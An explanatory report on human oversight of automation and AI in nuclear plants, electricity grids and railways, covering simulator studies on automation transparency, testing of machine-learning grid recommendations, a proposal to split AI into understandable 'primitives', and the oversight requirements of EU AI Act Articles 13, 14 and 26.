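In a nuclear plant, automatic protection systems handle the fastest emergencies, and the crew often has longer to work out what has happened. But a plant contains so many automatic functions that operators may not know which one is affecting the equipment they are trying to control. An interlock, for example, blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. If an interlock stops a pump from starting because a tank is nearly empty, an operator who cannot see this may think the pump is broken.

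*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews worked in a full-scale plant simulator. In the first two, the researchers made the automation of individual components, such as interlocks and controllers, visible to operators, and crews performed better, as they had expected.

In the third experiment, a program took over plant operations by carrying out the steps of a procedure. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the researchers added two displays for monitoring this plant-wide automation. Transparency did not produce the same benefits this time.

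One possible reason is where the information appeared. An operator checking a pump would notice a message beside its symbol but would have to look away from the equipment to read a separate display about the procedure. Another is that a program working through a procedure is harder to follow than a single interlock. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because the type of automation and the type of display changed together. Researchers could test them by showing some crews the procedure program's actions beside the affected equipment and showing other crews the same actions on a separate display.

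Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded plant operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They warn that showing everything an advanced system is doing would almost certainly overload its operators.

Skraaning and colleagues also considered what nuclear plants could learn from explainable AI (XAI). Human factors researchers had mostly chosen between showing automation to the operator and hiding it. Skraaning's team found a third option in XAI, which is to give the operator a simplified account of a system that nobody can follow in full. They compare this to a translucent box, call it "attainable comprehension", and think the nuclear industry may need it for systems that learn.

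The report says this simplified account is meant to help operators justify the system's decisions and build trust in them. But an account can also justify a wrong decision and build trust in it, so an operator would also need to know what the simplification leaves out. The report also identifies a need for traceability, which lets owners and regulators find out how a failure occurred and prevent it from happening again. Investigators have weeks to do this and can compare several explanation methods, so XAI may be easier to use after an incident than during one.

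### Electricity grids and disrupted railways

Grid operators often plan for faults using contingency analysis, in which they check whether the grid would stay within its limits if any single piece of equipment failed. Suppose two identical power lines each carry 60 megawatts and can safely carry 100. If one fails, the other would have to carry 120, so the operator needs a plan to remove at least 20 megawatts from it. She could do this by reducing generation at one end of the line and increasing it at the other.

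Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, studied an early neural network that recommends such plans. Several plans can solve the same problem, so instead of marking each decision right or wrong, the researchers measured how long the operator took, how much she changed the grid, and how far any equipment remained outside its limits. They also recorded her heart rate to estimate mental effort and asked how much she trusted the system. They tested only one pilot participant, so the study is more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence about the network.

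A grid operator may not need to know why a neural network chose a plan if she can simulate the result. In the example, the simulation would show whether the second line stayed below 100 megawatts after the first one failed. This tests the plan even if the network's reasons were poor or its explanation was unfaithful. The test requires an accurate simulator and enough time, and it does not show whether a better plan exists.

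The European research project AI4REALNET is developing AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management. It covers AI that assists a person, AI that works and learns together with people, and AI that acts autonomously under human supervision. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* that supervisors of autonomous AI have to judge and take responsibility for suggestions they can no longer understand, even when the AI provides explanations. Supervisors also become passive, lose skills and grow complacent, much as Bainbridge described.

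Dettling and colleagues propose dividing the AI into "primitives", small autonomous programs whose purpose and operation people can easily understand. The operator would set the strategy and priorities and decide when to use each program. To identify suitable primitives, they break a person's work into goals, tasks and subtasks, and rate each subtask on whether its purpose is clear, whether people can follow how it produces a result, and whether it is a manageable size.

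For a railway traffic controller dealing with a blocked line, a useful primitive would find every train due to use the blocked section during a given period. The controller could check the resulting list against the timetable, then decide which trains to divert. "Select the best rerouting strategy" would be a poor primitive because it combines several actions and trade-offs.

In the four-stage model of automation, the better primitive stops at analysis, which should make its errors easier to catch. But she may most need help choosing the strategy, especially if dozens of trains are late and each diversion affects the others. She may also have to coordinate many small programs during the busiest part of her shift. Dettling and colleagues had not yet built or tested any primitives, so it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

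### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (2024) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, water, gas or heating. A system that protects a power line from damage could qualify as high-risk, but one that only forecasts electricity prices probably would not.

Cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment have their own European safety laws. Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not apply directly to AI that falls under those laws, but the EU must take the two articles' requirements into account when it writes new rules for these products.

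Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer, usually an organisation such as a grid company, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 13 does not prescribe an explanation method, and a company could receive much of this information in a manual that operators do not consult during a shift.

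Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the questions the article does not settle.

| What overseers must be able to do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect abnormal behaviour | Will they notice a rare failure after months without one? |
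| Stay aware of automation bias | Does awareness help them reject wrong advice? |
| Interpret the output correctly | How long does this take when they are busy? |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Do they still have the skill to do the task themselves? |
| Intervene or bring the system safely to a stop | Is there enough time, and who or what takes over? |

The last requirement is particularly difficult to meet for continuous processes. If an operator stops a program that recommends changes to the grid, the grid keeps running while she thinks. Similarly, a remote operator who switches off a ship's automation still has to control a moving ship.

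Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not mention time or workload, although a regulator might interpret "support" to include enough staff. A signaller with full authority to override a route could still be too busy to do so, for example because they are on the phone when the system sets it.

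High-risk systems on the Act's own list, which includes critical infrastructure, originally had to comply by August 2026, and those in products that other EU safety laws already covered had until August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Developers could use the extra time to test oversight with operators. Article 14 does not explicitly require a trial in which the system fails and researchers record whether operators notice. A developer might try to satisfy the article with an override button and a training session on automation bias, but neither would show that an operator could recognise a bad recommendation in time to override it.
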